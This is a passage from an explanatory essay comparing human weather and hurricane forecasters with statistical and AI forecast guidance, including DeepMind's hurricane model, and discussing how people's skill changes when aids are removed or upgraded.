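Weather forecasters get the feedback that the annotators lacked, because they find out within days whether they were right. Hogarth used their work as his example of a kind learning environment. They also have strong aids to start from. Numerical models simulate the atmosphere using physical equations, but their raw output has recurring errors, such as temperatures that are always too high in one valley. Statistical correction estimates these errors from past forecasts and removes them. Averaging several models usually reduces the error further, because their mistakes partly cancel out.

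*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, compares such aids with the forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for 30 cities between July and early November 2003. Each city had its own forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather well. In the table, a day of large change is one when the temperature differed by at least 10 °F from the day before. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Lower figures are better in every column.

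| | Temperature error, all days | Temperature error, days of large change | Rain (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 2.35 °F | 3.64 °F | 0.094 |
| Best single corrected model | 2.56 °F | 3.63 °F | 0.093 |
| Average of four corrected models | 2.29 °F | 3.48 °F | 0.090 |

The forecasters predicted temperature better than any single model, but an average of the models' forecasts, which required no judgement, did slightly better still. The forecasters were a little more accurate than the average on the first day's high (an error of 2.04 °F against 2.10 °F) but less accurate on the first night's low (2.26 °F against 2.10 °F).

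On days of large change, the forecasters fell further behind the average and lost their lead over the best single model, even though people often expect expertise to matter most in unusual weather.

The forecasters had learned something about the models' errors. The four-model average tended to predict highs that were slightly too low in summer and slightly too high from mid-September. The forecasters' predictions erred in the same directions, but a little less. Still, the comparison covers only about four mostly warm months, and Baars and colleagues do not test whether the small difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

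A longer record comes from the Weather Prediction Center, the US government office that forecasts rain and temperature for the whole country. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, measured its forecasts of where at least an inch of rain would fall in a day. They used the threat score:

threat score = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms).

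Over the two decades to 2012, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main American models, even though those models improved greatly. The score of one of them, the Global Forecast System, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of improvement, it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' level. An earlier study had put the lead at 14 years in 2001, so the lead had barely shrunk as the models improved. But the forecasters' yearly scores rose and fell with the models' (correlations of about 0.9), and most of the forecasters' improvement seems to have come from better guidance.

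The forecasters' margin over the more accurate model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was only 5% to 15%, but it nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012. Novak and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have learned when to depart from this model. If so, this is a real example of the kind of learning that Berger and colleagues hope for. But the office had also put more emphasis on starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence was high, so instruction may explain part of the gain. Improvements in the other models that the forecasters could consult may also have contributed.

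The record for daily high temperatures is more mixed. The forecasters' advantage over one set of statistically corrected guidance shrank over 30 years, then recovered to about 5% in the last seven. The recovery followed a 2004 change that let them choose how much weight to give each model and then edit the resulting blend. Their preliminary forecasts were 4% to 5% more accurate than guidance that came out four hours later, so their lead did not come only from seeing later data.

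The forecasters also improved this guidance more when they made large changes. Their frequent small changes reduced the error by about 5%, while their rare changes of 8 °F or more reduced it by about 15%. Grove and Meehl would have wanted to see this, since a large change presumably reflects strong evidence. But by the time the forecasters issued their final forecast, they could have seen the European model's latest predictions, so a large departure from the American guidance may sometimes have meant following a better model.

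The forecasters' advantage disappeared against the strongest automated guidance. For rain, Novak and colleagues compared them with a bias-corrected weighted average of several models, which was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. In 2012, it predicted an inch of rain in a day about as well as they did. It also matched them on three inches, an extreme event where their judgement might have been expected to matter more. People still contributed to this guidance, because its developers adjusted its settings about every six weeks. For high temperatures five to seven days ahead, the bias-corrected average of many runs of the European model was significantly more accurate than the forecasters.

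Forecasters did better with maps of air pressure, scoring higher than each of the four models and model averages tested at every range from three to seven days. Their lead over all four was statistically significant only at six days. Novak and colleagues found it hard to imagine forecasters adding accuracy as the guidance improved further. But they proposed testing whether forecasters could learn to beat the best guidance with training, tools and quick feedback.

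### Hurricanes and AI weather models

The US National Hurricane Center's records provide a later, unplanned version of that test. Its specialists issue a new forecast for each tropical storm every six hours, with access to the main models' predictions. After each season, the Center scores the official forecasts and the models on the same cases, using only model versions that were available in time for the forecast.

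Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, found that the specialists' official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go were more accurate than the Center's consensus aids, which combine several models. The only model to beat the specialists there was Google DeepMind's AI model, which learns patterns from large amounts of past data. It was slightly more accurate up to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat both the specialists and the consensus aids from two to five days ahead, although the specialists set accuracy records of their own.

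The specialists' lead over the Atlantic consensus aids in 2025 may partly reflect better information rather than synergy. The Center began using AI models in late June 2025 but added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2025, the specialists could therefore see a better model that the aids seem to have lacked. Over the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025, the specialists were about as accurate as the best consensus aids.

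DeepMind's model led again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's five-day forecasts of storm tracks were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. The model and the specialists predicted storm strength about equally well, and one of the Center's own consensus aids did best.

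The specialists could have nearly matched the model's accuracy by copying its track forecasts, so a year's experience with it had not closed the gap. Their choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because forecasters have many models to choose from each season, and the most accurate one is known only afterwards and may owe some of its lead to luck. When the 2025 season began, forecasters could not have known that this new model would do so well. By 2026 they had only a short record to judge it by. The 2025 Atlantic season had just 13 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors.

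The specialists aim for steadiness as well as accuracy, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. They therefore wait to see whether a shift in the models is a real trend. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller errors overall but jumped about, while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, judged that the official forecasts settled on the storm's track sooner.

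ECMWF's *Comparison of deterministic forecasts generated by computer models and manual methods* goes further and argues that models and forecasters cannot really be compared, because forecasters deliberately smooth out unpredictable detail. But it says they do this partly to improve accuracy, so an accuracy score still fairly tests part of their work. An organisation could also smooth a model's forecasts automatically. The value of steady forecasts therefore explains some of the specialists' shortfall, but does not by itself require a person to make the final decision.

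The specialists seem to add more when a storm strengthens suddenly. Meteorologists call this *rapid intensification* when the storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) within 24 hours. For these cases in the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. They also had a higher threat score for storms that did intensify rapidly. In the eastern Pacific, some models and consensus aids did better than the specialists beyond 36 hours.

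The evidence for this advantage has two limits. The threat-score comparison leaves out storms that never intensified rapidly, so it omits some of the false alarms that a forecaster quicker to predict rapid intensification would raise. The period it covers also includes at most one season with DeepMind's model, which roughly matched the official forecasts of Atlantic storm strength in 2025.

### When the aid is removed or changed

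Experience with an aid could also leave people less able to work without it. After the first 24 videos, Xu and colleagues took the AI away and had everyone annotate 12 more videos by hand. People who had used the zealous AI were as fast as people who had never had an AI. People who had used the restrained AI were slower than both groups, mainly because the less experienced among them had slowed down. They also had lower recall than people who had used the zealous AI, a difference that came mainly from the more experienced annotators.

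Xu and colleagues suggest that people who spent weeks with the restrained AI came to accept its incomplete boxes as good enough. People who used the zealous AI, which marked nearly every face, may have learned a higher standard. The researchers also blame the restrained AI's tracking software, whose developers designed it to run without people.

This is limited evidence of lost skill, because the researchers compared different groups of people and did not test the same annotators before they had the AI. The restrained AI's former users took longer than people who had always worked by hand, but the researchers do not report that they missed more faces. They describe both formerly aided groups as still having higher recall. Those groups' results became more uneven, because some of the weaker annotators had apparently worked to a higher standard only while they had the AI.

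Forecasters work with guidance all the time, so we can't tell from their records how well they would do alone. Meteorologists have worried about losing a different skill, recognising when to depart from the guidance. Novak and colleagues cite a 2003 warning that forecasters may get worse at this as automation increases. A rule to override an aid only on strong evidence could make this worse, because people who rarely override get little practice at it. Novak and colleagues recommend keeping forecasters engaged in the whole process, but they give no measurement of how much skill forecasters lose.

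A change to the aid can also make what people have learned out of date. Automated systems face the same problem, and some of them adapt quickly. Woodcock and Engel (2005), in *Operational Consensus Forecasts*, describe one that combines several forecasts and adjusts to an upgraded model within 30 days. The Weather Prediction Center's correction for temperature shows why this takes time. For each place, a program keeps an estimate of the model's usual error and subtracts it from the next forecast. It updates the estimate as follows:

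new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error.

Suppose a model has always been 3 degrees too warm, and an upgrade removes this error overnight. With one update a day, the program would still be subtracting 1.6 degrees after 30 days, so its forecasts would be too cold. A forecaster who knew about the upgrade, which is a broken leg in Meehl's sense, could allow for it from the first day. But a forecaster who had learned to lower the old model's temperatures and didn't know about the upgrade would make the same mistake as the program, and might take longer to correct it.

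Users can adapt sooner if somebody tests the new version for them. According to the National Weather Service (2026), the Hurricane Center and its partners tested new AI models thoroughly before using them for decisions in 2025, and the Center brought them into its work as forecasters gained experience. But many of these models were still under development, and forecasts from some of them were sometimes late.

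What forecasters have learned about the European Centre's AI weather model may soon be out of date. They had good reason to distrust its predictions of hurricane strength, which were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. In August 2026, the Centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. So far the correction applies only to the model's single main forecast, not to the set of many runs that hurricane forecasters mostly rely on, so Local 10 advises continued caution about those runs. For now, forecasters need to remember which kind of forecast they are looking at, and they will have to change their habits again if the Centre extends the correction to the full set.
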